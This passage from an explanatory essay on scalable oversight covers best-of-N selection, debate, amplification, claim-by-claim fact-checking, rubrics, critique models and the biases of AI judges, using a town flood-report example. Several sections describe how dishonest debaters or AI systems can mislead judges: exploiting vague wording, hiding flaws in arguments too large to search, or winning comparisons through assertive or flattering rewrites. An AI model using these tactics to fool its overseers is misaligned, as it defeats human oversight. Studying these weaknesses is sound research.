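She also sees how much the AI's advice varies. If twelve reports recommend the wall and eight the storage basin, she learns that the recommendation depends partly on chance, which she couldn't have learned from a single confident report. The differences between reports can also help her find mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe self-verification, in which a model compares candidates to locate possible errors, because models recognise errors better once they know where to look. In their tests with the larger Llama model,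 however, self-verification averaged 66.9%, slightly worse than taking the first candidate.

Selecting a candidate also doesn't require a list of correct answers. Training a verifier or checking its accuracy may require one, but taking a majority vote or having an official choose between reports doesn't. The method can therefore be used for fuzzy tasks, where nobody can write such a list.

Finally, the number of candidates can be small. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that four attempts gave one coding model 83% of the improvement it got from fifty. A small set also limits the damage from an unreliable judge. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that wrongly approved candidates lower the success rate by at most the number of candidates times the judge's rate of false approvals. With five candidates and a 1% rate, the loss is at most five percentage points.

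### What has to hold for free-form text

The candidates must differ in ways that matter to the decision. Twenty reports that vary in wording but all omit the survey don't give the official a useful choice. Brown and colleagues relied on temperature alone for variety but suggest adding other sources. For example, AlphaCode, a programming system, varies the descriptive tags in its prompts. For the flood report, the AI could write some candidates assuming that the wall is a mistake.

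The judge must also be able to tell which differences matter. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model wrote 32 solutions to each GSM8K problem. At least one solution was correct for 77% of the problems, but a verifier that checked only format chose correctly 21% of the time, no better than picking at random. An official who judges flood reports by layout could do as badly, and more candidates give her more chances to find one that merely looks good. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that selection on questions about videos was worthwhile only when the verifier was clearly stronger than the model that wrote the answers, whereas in oversight the judge is usually weaker.

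The best candidate must also be good enough to use. As in a pairwise comparison, the winner may still be unacceptable. The experiments above mostly avoid this problem because they count each answer as right or wrong, so a correct selection is acceptable by definition.

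## The case for splitting an output into claims that can be checked

With best-of-N, the official still has to judge complete reports. Supporters of decomposition would give her smaller questions instead. She can't tell whether the wall is right for the town, but she can compare a cost with the contractor's estimate or find a site on a map. If enough of the judgment can be broken into such questions, they argue, she can supervise a system with far more knowledge than she has. Researchers first developed the idea to train AI, and now also use it to check facts in long texts and to mark professional work.

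### Answering a large question through smaller ones

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, coined the term "factored cognition" for the hypothesis that people can do sophisticated thinking by dividing it into many small, mostly independent tasks. It ran experiments in which each participant worked on one piece of a problem without seeing the rest.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduces iterated amplification, a training method built on a similar idea. The method is meant for tasks such as setting economic policy, which one person can neither do nor judge.

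To train the AI, a person receives a question and writes a sub-question that would help answer it. A copy of the AI answers the sub-question. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person answers the original question, and the AI learns to predict that answer from the question alone. At first the AI answers at random, so the person succeeds only with questions she could have answered unaided. Once the AI has learned to answer those, she can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which the AI then learns too. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training examples.

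Their main illustration is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The person could ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Cost can be split further into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the AI can estimate construction costs by looking up comparable projects. The choice between a flood wall and a storage basin could be split in much the same way. An AI that searched for risks might find the ground survey even though the report omits it. Somebody still has to weigh the answers, which takes value judgments such as how much risk the town should accept.

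A person judging an output doesn't have to read all of it. If she wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, she can ask about smaller and smaller parts of it until each question depends on a single fact.

Decomposition doesn't have to be efficient for the method to work. A person working with several copies of the AI only has to do better than one copy alone. If ten copies together did 10% better than one, the AI would still have something to learn from.

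Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles with known answers. In one, the AI had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. To help answer this for twelve shuffles, the AI can ask where the item is after six, and then where an item starting from that position would be after six more. The AI learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while direct training used tens of millions of examples. Accuracy dropped slightly with each extra level of splitting, because one answer then depended on several sub-answers being correct.

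However, a short program did the splitting in these experiments. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can divide up real tasks, as the official would have to.

### Narrowing a dispute to one statement

Amplification has to answer every sub-question, whereas debate follows only the disputed one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AIs answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

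"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first AI objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything about the two places, and the exchange ends when one side believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The full case for the right answer may be an enormous tree of points and replies. If both sides make their strongest reply at each step, a single path through the tree is evidence about the whole tree.

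On the flood report, one AI could defend the wall while another uses the survey to argue that the ground is too unstable. The defender concedes that unstable ground would rule out the wall but claims that the surveyors drilled further upstream. The opponent then points to borehole 3 on the survey's map, which lies on the line of the wall. The official now only has to compare the map with the site plan instead of judging the whole 1,500-word report.

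She could settle the matter this way because the defender conceded that unstable ground would rule out the wall. If the defender had argued instead that deeper foundations would solve the problem for £300,000, the AIs would have had to narrow the question of foundations too. The survey must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues let the AIs reveal short passages from documents too long for the judge to read, but they warn that debate works only if those passages cannot be false.

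A claimed total can be checked by repeatedly halving the list it covers. Suppose the defender claims that the wall protects 700 of the town's 1,024 houses. It must then give a figure for each half of the list of houses. If the total is wrong, either the two figures don't add up to 700 or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a half whose figure it believes is wrong, and the defender splits that half the same way. After ten halvings, one house is left. The official only has to add each pair of figures and check whether that house stands behind the wall.

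Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to describe what a judge gains from debate. Let H be a judge who can check only short arguments about a question q. The judge can then settle questions of these forms:

- without help: H(q)
- with one argument: ∃x H(q, x)
- with an argument and a reply: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The last line means that some argument x convinces the judge whatever the reply y is. Each further round adds another step to the formula. One argument lets the judge settle problems in the class NP, whose answers are quick to check once found. A long enough debate covers the class PSPACE, which is believed to be much larger and includes perfect play in many board games. This assumes both AIs play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for debates with human judges.

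The original analysis also allowed the honest AI an unrealistic amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces versions of debate in which the honest AI can win with far less computation, even against a dishonest opponent that can use exponentially more.

The 2018 proposal included one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4% of digits from randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% when two AIs chose the pixels to support rival answers. The AIs could not alter the pixels, so they had fewer ways to mislead than a debater who uses words.

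In experiments by Barnes and colleagues, human experts stood in for AIs and debated physics puzzles. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers therefore wrote rules to force debaters to narrow the dispute. Each side supports its position with two to four claims, and the other side raises objections. A debater can accept an objection or challenge it, and a challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. In the last round, the judge decides only whether a claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached, and this verdict settles the whole debate.

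Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording by reinterpreting their earlier claims, so the researchers let debaters cross-examine a copy of their opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote any contradiction to the judge. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and were still finding failures when they published. One unsolved problem was an argument so large that the honest side could not find the flaw in it.

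### Checking a long text claim by claim

An output's claims can be checked without an opponent. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split AI-written biographies into short factual claims and checked them against Wikipedia. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAFE, which searches the web for evidence instead.

Most systems work roughly as follows, though the details vary. Suppose the flood report says of the wall, "It would cost £6 million and protect 700 houses, which makes it an attractive option."

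1. A program splits the report into sentences.
2. A language model extracts the claims. This sentence contains three: the cost, the number of houses and the attractiveness of the option.
3. The model rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it by itself. "It" becomes "the proposed riverfront wall".
4. The model drops claims that nobody can check, such as the one about attractiveness.
5. The system looks for evidence, such as the contractor's estimate and the property register.
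6. A person or model compares each claim with the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.

A formula then combines the verdicts into a score. The fourth step would probably also remove the sentence that matters most to the council, "The town should build the wall", because no document can confirm a recommendation.

Recent models make few mistakes when they extract claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract claims from AI-written texts about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 of these texts by hand. They found that 409 matched the text, 397 made sense on their own, and the model had missed three claims.

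Fifteen encyclopaedic texts are a small and fairly easy sample. A planning report contains more conditions and comparisons, which are harder to split into separate claims. The count of missing claims also covers only claims that were in the texts, so it would not include something a text left out, such as the ground survey.

The same experiments provide some evidence that small units are easier to judge. Bouchard and colleagues had two AI models mark the same claims and sentences as correct or incorrect against Wikipedia articles. The two graders agreed on 88.8% to 92.0% of claims, depending on which system had written the text, but on only 81.5% to 85.0% of sentences. One likely reason is that a sentence can mix true and false claims, so the graders have to decide how to mark it. Agreement doesn't prove that the graders were right, and both had the relevant article to consult.

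Judging each claim separately also makes it possible to repair a text by removing the weakest claims, which a single mark for the whole text would not identify. Bouchard and colleagues generated ten more answers to each question and measured how strongly those answers supported each claim in the original. About 72% of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash were correct, and removing the half with the least support raised that to about 90%.

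Errors in the splitting can distort the result even if every later verdict is right. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes three tests of a good split. The claims together should cover everything in the text, each claim should be faithful to it, and no two claims should repeat each other. Faithfulness matters because a model may correct an error as it extracts a claim. If a report gives the wrong year for a flood and the extracted claim gives the right one, the report gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

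Huang measures repetition by grouping claims that mean the same thing and calculating

−Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Four different claims about the wall score log 4, or about 1.39, while four rewordings of its cost score zero. A model that returned the whole report as one claim would pass the first two tests easily but also score zero here.

Splitting can also go too far. Bouchard and colleagues turned each claim into a question to see whether an AI answered it consistently. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a natural question is what her profession was. But she was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a different answer could be just as correct. The original sentence listed all five professions, which gives the question one complete answer. In most of their tests, this method worked better on sentences than on claims.

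### Rubrics

A rubric applies the same idea to quality by checking the output against a list of criteria instead of checking the output's own claims. Two benchmarks from 2025 use very detailed rubrics.

Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) built *HealthBench* from 5,000 conversations about health. Together, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for judging the AI's next reply, with a separate rubric for each conversation. A criterion might require the reply to recommend emergency care or to ask about a missing detail. A language model checks whether the reply meets each criterion. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a harmful statement can cancel out points the reply earned elsewhere.

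*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses a deeper structure for a larger task. The AI has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper by writing all the code itself. The benchmark covers 20 papers and has 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, an average of about 416 per paper. Each paper's authors helped write its rubric.

The criteria form a tree. The top criterion is whether the AI reproduced the paper's main contributions. It divides into individual experiments, and then into the steps of each experiment. The designers kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check each remaining item in less than about 15 minutes. These items cover whether the necessary code exists, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. The verdicts are then weighted and combined, level by level, into a single score.

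A flood rubric could work the same way. "Is the recommendation sound?" might divide into questions about costs, protection and construction risks, and the question about construction risks might divide further into access, ground conditions and effects on neighbouring buildings. The official could answer "Does the report cite a ground survey for both sites?" in a minute, but an expert would probably have to write the question. HealthBench relied on physicians for that expertise, and PaperBench relied on the papers' authors.

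### Why checking parts can take fewer checks

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best-of-Evidence* that checking claims can require far fewer steps than checking complete candidates. Suppose the right answer depends on M yes-or-no factors. For the flood report, these might include whether the ground under the wall is stable and whether the storage basin would flood farmland. Each combination of answers is one candidate, so there are 2^M candidates, and exactly one gets every factor right.

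Checking one factor rules out half the remaining candidates, because they all take a position on it. After M checks only the right candidate is left. Checking a whole candidate shows only whether it is the right one, so a "no" rules out a single candidate. After q such checks and a final guess, the chance of success is

P(success) = q/2^M + ((2^M − q)/2^M) × (1/(2^M − q)) = (q + 1)/2^M

The first term is the chance that the right candidate was among those checked. The second is the chance that it wasn't, multiplied by the chance of guessing it from the rest.

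With ten factors there are 1,024 candidates. Ten factor checks always find the right one, while ten candidate checks succeed with probability 11/1,024, or about 1%. Reaching a 95% chance of success would take 972 candidate checks.

Most of the benefit comes from the last few checks. After five factor checks, 32 candidates remain and a guess is right only 3% of the time, while after nine it is right half the time. An official who could check only some of the factors would therefore gain much less than the comparison suggests.

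The proof assumes that somebody knows all the factors in advance. If ground stability were an eleventh factor that nobody had listed, the ten checks would leave two candidates that differed only on whether the ground was stable. The official would have to guess which was right, even though whether the wall stands up depends on it.

The factors must also be independent. In the proof, every combination is equally likely, so knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others. If some combinations are much more likely, the judge can check those candidates first, which reduces the advantage of checking factors separately. Real factors can also interact. A weak site and a limited budget might each be manageable alone but together rule out the wall.

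Finally, the judge must check every factor without error. If each verdict is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all ten verdicts are right only about 60% of the time. The judge of whole candidates also gets very little information in this comparison. A real official who rejected a report could often say what was wrong with it, and that fault would count against other reports that shared it.

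Zhang and colleagues note that real sets of candidates may not contain every combination. In their experiments, an AI wrote 16 answers to each question about a medical image, and a larger model checked either complete answers or single claims, such as which part of the body the image showed. Choosing checks with the researchers' method improved accuracy over a majority vote by only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points on four sets of questions, and on two of them the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

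Checks of single claims did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 means no help, the larger model's judgments of single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, while its judgments of complete answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72. On three of the four sets, a model of the same strength decided which answers counted as correct, which may have favoured the judgments of complete answers. But judgments of complete answers also did better on the fourth set, which had an answer key (0.64 against at most 0.53). A claim that is easy to check may not help in choosing an answer, for instance when every candidate answer names the same part of the body.

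## The objection that the hard part is moved, not removed

Sceptics argue that easy checks can give a judge little information because a reduction leaves the hardest part of judging to whoever writes the drafts, the claims or the criteria. For the flood report, the hardest part is knowing that it should discuss the ground under the wall. The official may then answer every question correctly and still approve a bad recommendation.

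### The argument in steps

1. Judging an open-ended output means working out what a good answer would contain, noticing what is missing, deciding what matters, and checking what the output states.
2. In a reduction, the judge mostly checks or compares material that someone else has supplied.
3. A judge can be good at assessing what is in front of her and bad at noticing what is absent.
4. So her accuracy on the narrow questions doesn't show that her overall verdict is right. The verdict also depends on whether the supplier included the facts that decide the matter.

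A simple formula shows how much the supplier matters:

P(judge catches the flaw) = P(material reveals the flaw) × P(judge recognises it, if revealed)

If the material reveals the flaw 30% of the time and the official recognises it in 95% of those cases, she catches it 28.5% of the time. Perfect judgment would raise that only to 30%.

Tests of AI judges support the third step. *AbsenceBench* (2025) measured how well language models detect text removed from a document. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models that saw both versions side by side scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at spotting added text, depending on the subject. Their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to spot omissions. Fewer omissions made the task harder, which suggests that a single survey missing from a report would be especially hard to detect. The models did much better when markers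 showed where text was missing, but only someone who already knows about a gap can mark it. The official's task is harder still, because she has no complete version to compare with the report.

### The same omission under each reduction

If the official compares two drafts that both omit the survey, neither draft gives her a reason to ask about the ground. She also still has to decide whether clear writing matters more than a careful treatment of costs, so comparing drafts leaves her with more of the original work than checking a list of claims does. Julian Michael mentions a related training problem in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, which is that researchers have done little work on how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that improves the model.

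With best-of-N, the AI writes twenty reports and a judge picks the best. If the AI sometimes finds the survey, writing more reports gives the official a better chance of seeing it. But if the only copy is on paper in the county archive, all twenty reports will omit it, and even a perfect judge can't pick one that includes it.

Splitting the report into claims removes even more of the original work. The official receives forty statements, and none of them is "The ground under the wall can support it". The recommendation depends on that assumption, but the report never states it, so a system that extracts claims from the text will miss it.

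Even if a reduction only moves the difficult work, it helps when that work goes to someone who does it better, such as an engineer who writes the criteria. The danger is greatest when the AI being supervised supplies the choices or claims, because the judge then doesn't see what that AI overlooks.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Supporters of reductions often rely on the broader principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for this principle in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to do most of the research on making AI safe, with people evaluating the results. That plan saves work only if evaluating research takes less effort than doing it.

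Leike points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews together take about twelve, yet committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because both missed the same flaw. Leike claims only that the principle seems to hold for writing a paper that gets into the conference.

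He also describes exceptions. Buyers can't check the contents of nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and poor products are often widespread. Material designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. And if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. The flood report is like the supplements because the official can't test the wall before the town builds it.

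John Wentworth rejected the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). His counterexample is that writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. He thinks the principle seems general because people have in mind problems whose solutions are easy to check.

One reply to Wentworth is that a customer can ask for a program that obviously stops and send back anything unclear. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller one instead of measuring a pile that barely exceeds six inches. Leike likewise says that if an AI writes code that depends on a number being prime and can't give evidence that it is, people can throw the code away.

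This works for doubts the judge already has. The official can reject a cost estimate because she can see that it lacks support, but she has no reason to send back a clear report over a survey she has never heard of.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) draws the opposite lesson from consumer goods. Wentworth expects that if he researched a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and he would have paid to avoid. He doesn't notice them when he buys because he doesn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer has little reason to fix them. One commenter objects that a purchase only has to improve the buyer's life, and that people gain enormously by relying on work they could not do themselves.

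Leike and Wentworth could both be right, because Leike compares the effort of evaluating work with the effort of producing it, while Wentworth asks whether the buyer will notice what is wrong. Checking the flood report may take the official a hundredth of the work of writing it, and she may still miss the survey.

### What the analogy with mathematics covers

Leike's mathematical example is the belief that computers can't quickly solve some problems in NP, the class of problems where evidence for a "yes" is quick to check. Most computer scientists share this belief, though nobody has proved it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

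If the belief is correct, then for a large class of problems, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. But each of these problems has a precise test that a computer can run quickly, and the analogy can't show that judging a flood report is one of these problems.

It is also easier to prove that a report omits a decisive fact than to prove that it includes them all. One document can prove an omission, but proving that there are none would mean ruling out every document that might change the recommendation. The question of whether a report includes every decisive fact therefore resembles the problems mathematicians call co-NP, which have quick evidence for a "no". A comment under Wentworth's 2022 post makes the same comparison for whether a plan is free of hidden messages, which isn't easy to confirm by reading the plan.

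Software has the same asymmetry. Wei points out that people can quickly check whether a website works, even though building one like Instagram takes engineers years. But a site that works can still have a security hole. A reported hole is usually easy to confirm, but confirming that there are none is harder because it means considering every possible attack.

Many judgments also lack a precise test. A comment under Wentworth's 2024 post gives the example of a shopper choosing the best refrigerator according to her own long-term values. She can't write a test that only the best refrigerator would pass. Even a mathematical proof would not help, because it would rest on assumptions about her values that she couldn't check. Another comment replies that choosing a refrigerator is not a problem in the complexity-theory sense, so the theory can't classify it as easy or hard to check.

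The same difficulty affects the flood report. The council may ask for the defence that protects the most houses, but it may also care about fairness between neighbourhoods. Michael notes that people's instructions can differ from what they want, which can differ from what they would want after reflection. If the council and an engineer wrote down exactly what the report must establish, checking it against their list might be quick. The analogy would then cover the checking, but not the difficulty of writing the list.

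### Criteria that experts write once

Defenders can accept this and point out that many judges can use the same list. An engineer could write the rubric question about ground conditions once, and every town with a similar choice could use it.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gives an example from medicine. The researchers removed an important examination finding from a clinical note in two different ways. An AI judge that assessed the whole note passed the original and both altered versions. A fact-by-fact check identified the missing finding in the version that had lost it completely, and a physician who did not know which version was which agreed with the check. This is a single case, and the consultation transcript mentioned the finding twice, so there was a record of what the note should contain. The town has no equivalent record for its report.

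Reuse is also limited because much of what matters depends on the case. HealthBench needed a separate rubric for each conversation, and PaperBench needed one for each paper. A general flood rubric would probably include a question about ground conditions, but it might not include one about an abandoned tunnel under a particular riverbank. A longer rubric would cover more of these possibilities, but it would take more expert time and include more questions that don't apply.

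Someone also has to choose the expert. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* argues that even a billionaire can't simply buy a cure for cancer, because he can't tell a person who knows how to find one from the thousands who wrongly claim to. A council that needs a flood wall can choose an expert fairly well by hiring a qualified engineer. It would have more trouble in a new field where nobody agrees who the experts are.

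Under this reply, the difficult work therefore remains, but an expert does it. This is worthwhile when experts know what to look for and many judges can use their criteria. It helps less when the AI knows more than anyone who could write the criteria.

### Critics that name what is missing

An AI can also look for omissions. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw in an answer. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can check this against the story even if she would never have noticed the omission herself.

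For the flood report, the critique could be "The report omits a survey showing that the ground under the wall is unstable." The official can ask for the survey and read its conclusion. The critic has turned an omission into a claim, so the official no longer has to think of the missing fact herself. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people with this kind of help found about 50% more flaws in summaries.

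In principle, critics can raise the standard that a good answer has to meet. Let H(q, a, c) mean that the judge recognises c as a valid critique of answer a to question q. The aim is then to find an answer for which

∀c ¬H(q, a, c)

This means that no possible critique would convince the judge. She only has to recognise good critiques, not produce them. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security flaw that no human has discovered. People can't train an AI to avoid it by labelling programs as safe or unsafe, because they would label the faulty programs as safe. But they might recognise the flaw once a critic described it.

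A real critic writes only a few critiques, so the lack of an objection doesn't prove that the report is sound. The critic must also have information about the survey or be able to find it. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write answers and critiques, so that the critic could recognize any mistake the writer could. But the critic would also lack any information the writer lacked, so if neither could reach the county archive, neither would mention the survey. Giving the critic access to different sources would help, but someone would have to know which sources to include.

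A critic may also notice a problem but be unable to explain it, just as people recognise a bus without being able to list their criteria. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between how well models recognised flawed answers and how well they pointed out the flaws to people, and found no clear sign that it was smaller in larger models. Leike called the gap surprisingly small but was worried that it didn't shrink as models grew. A dishonest AI might also hide a flaw in an argument too large for an honest critic to search.

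Finally, the official has to decide which omissions matter. A 1,500-word report leaves out almost everything known about the town. If a critic listed forty omissions, from the survey to the nesting habits of local birds, she would have to find the one that should change her decision. The critic could rank them by importance, but then she would depend on its ranking. Critics therefore help a judge notice what is missing, but the judge still has to do much of the work of deciding what matters.

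### When a partial check is enough

Defenders also argue that a check doesn't have to catch everything. In the comments under Wentworth's 2022 post, a sceptic says that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing a problem meant a death sentence. A defender replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

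How much a check helps depends on which faults it can detect. Suppose half of all flood reports are sound. Every sound report passes a check of its claims, and so do 80% of unsound ones. A pass then raises the chance that a report is sound from 50% to about 56%:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

If the only flaw in every unsound report is an omitted decisive fact, they all pass too, and the chance stays at 50%. Checking claims would still be worthwhile for catching false costs and invented sources. But it becomes harmful if the official skips the engineer's review because forty claims were correct, since that review could have found the survey.

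Whether moving the difficulty helps therefore depends on things experiments can measure. These include whether people who judge well in one format also judge well in another, how often the candidates or claims contain what the decision depends on, and whether correct verdicts on the parts lead to a correct verdict on the whole. Experiments can also test whether any benefit remains when an AI learns to get favourable verdicts and when it writes its own answers.

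## Does the form of the question change the judge's verdict?

To find out whether the form of a question matters, researchers show a judge the same outputs side by side and one at a time, and check whether the same output wins. Some of these experiments suggest that comparing outputs makes a judge easier to mislead, while others suggest that it makes the judge far more accurate. Nearly all of them used AI judges, so they are better evidence about automated judging than about human judges.

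### When a confident tone changes the winner

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring on pairs of answers that people had already judged. The pairs came from MT-Bench, which contains ordinary answers from several language models, and from the adversarial part of LLMBar, which pairs an answer that follows the instructions with one that looks better but doesn't follow them. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

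| Judge | Adversarial pairs, scoring | Adversarial pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparing two outputs worked better than scoring each one on ordinary pairs, but worse on adversarial pairs. The disadvantage on adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, and all four models tested are now old. The scoring method also differed between the ordinary pairs, from MT-Bench, and the adversarial pairs, from LLMBar. MT-Bench outputs got plain scores, which often tie, while LLMBar outputs got probability-weighted averages, which rarely do. Ties may explain part of why scoring did worse on ordinary pairs.

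Jeong and colleagues also had a judge list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers in each adversarial pair before choosing. Of the 100 explanations they read that ended in the wrong verdict, 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer, which the judge still chose. When GPT-4o mini instead assessed each answer separately before comparing them, its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 78.1% on adversarial pairs but fell from 67.2% to 64.1% on ordinary pairs.

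*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how the tone of an answer affects a judge's verdict. After a judge had chosen between two MT-Bench answers, another model rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. It had to keep every fact and mistake. Four judges, a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families, then judged the pairs again. The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two answers directly, but in only about 9% when they scored them separately. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results, so the flips don't simply reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

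The flip rate doesn't measure a judge's accuracy, because a rewrite might really improve a dull answer, and a judge that gave every answer a six would never flip. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 400 tasks whose format rules a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They asked judges only about those rules.

In one version, both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, so the correct verdict was a tie. Separate scores tied in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases, depending on the judge, but comparisons tied in only 2.4% to 7.3%, even though the judges could call a tie. In another version, one answer broke at least one rule, and the two large judges usually ranked it lower under either form. When the researchers made that answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while scores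 hardly changed. An assertive flood report could likewise beat a more careful one in a comparison, even if the judge's instructions mentioned only accuracy.

### The order of the answers, and preferences that run in a circle

A comparison also has to show one answer first. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that AI judges picked a system's answer 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second. That difference is larger than the median gain claimed for new systems in 53 published comparisons, which was about seven points.

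The order of the answers affects some judges more than others. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) swapped the two answers in each pair on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. The swap changed 29.3% of verdicts from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and 9.7% of verdicts from GPT-5.6 when it answered without reasoning. When GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before answering, the swap changed at most 2.6% of either model's verdicts.

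The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the answers. This cancels a steady preference for one position but requires twice as many judgments. A judge can also give different answers by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The order varied at random between repeats, so position may account for some of these reversals. Eleven verdicts were needed for their majority to match the majority of all fifty 95% of the time.

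A judge's preferences can also run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Tripathi and colleagues found these circles in 10.8% of cases for a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% for a large one. According to *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), circles generally become more common as the models being compared get closer in quality, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced more of them than GPT-4 Turbo. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt to prevent them with six different prompts had little success, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) still calls them pervasive.

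Separate scores can't rank A over B, B over C and C over A, because numbers have an order, though three drafts that the judge can't tell apart may tie. Adding more candidates to the same question can also change how the judge orders two of them. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers and then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases, depending on the model and on where the replacement appeared. An official who ranks several flood reports together might prefer A to B only because of which third report is included.

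### What separate scores miss

The strongest results for comparison come from Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The main experiment used four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI systems. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The dataset's own scores served as ground truth, though Landesberg acknowledges that they are only a stand-in for true quality.

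Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge can detect this without knowing which answer to a prompt is best. Suppose a judge gives 90 to all four reports on a simple drainage question and 60 to all four reports on the flood wall. If the engineer's marks follow the same pattern, the correlation across all eight reports will be high, but the scores won't help the town choose a report.

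Landesberg therefore measures how much of the possible benefit from selection the judge obtains:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

Each quality here is an average over all prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge that performs at chance, 100% for one that always finds the best candidate, and negative for one that does worse than chance.

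Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.7425, so perfect selection would gain 0.1575. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice between them is random and recovery is zero. If it ties only the best two, its picks average 0.80 and recovery is 0.0575 / 0.1575, or about 37%. If it always picked the second-best candidate, recovery would be −27%, even though it correctly ranked that candidate above two others.

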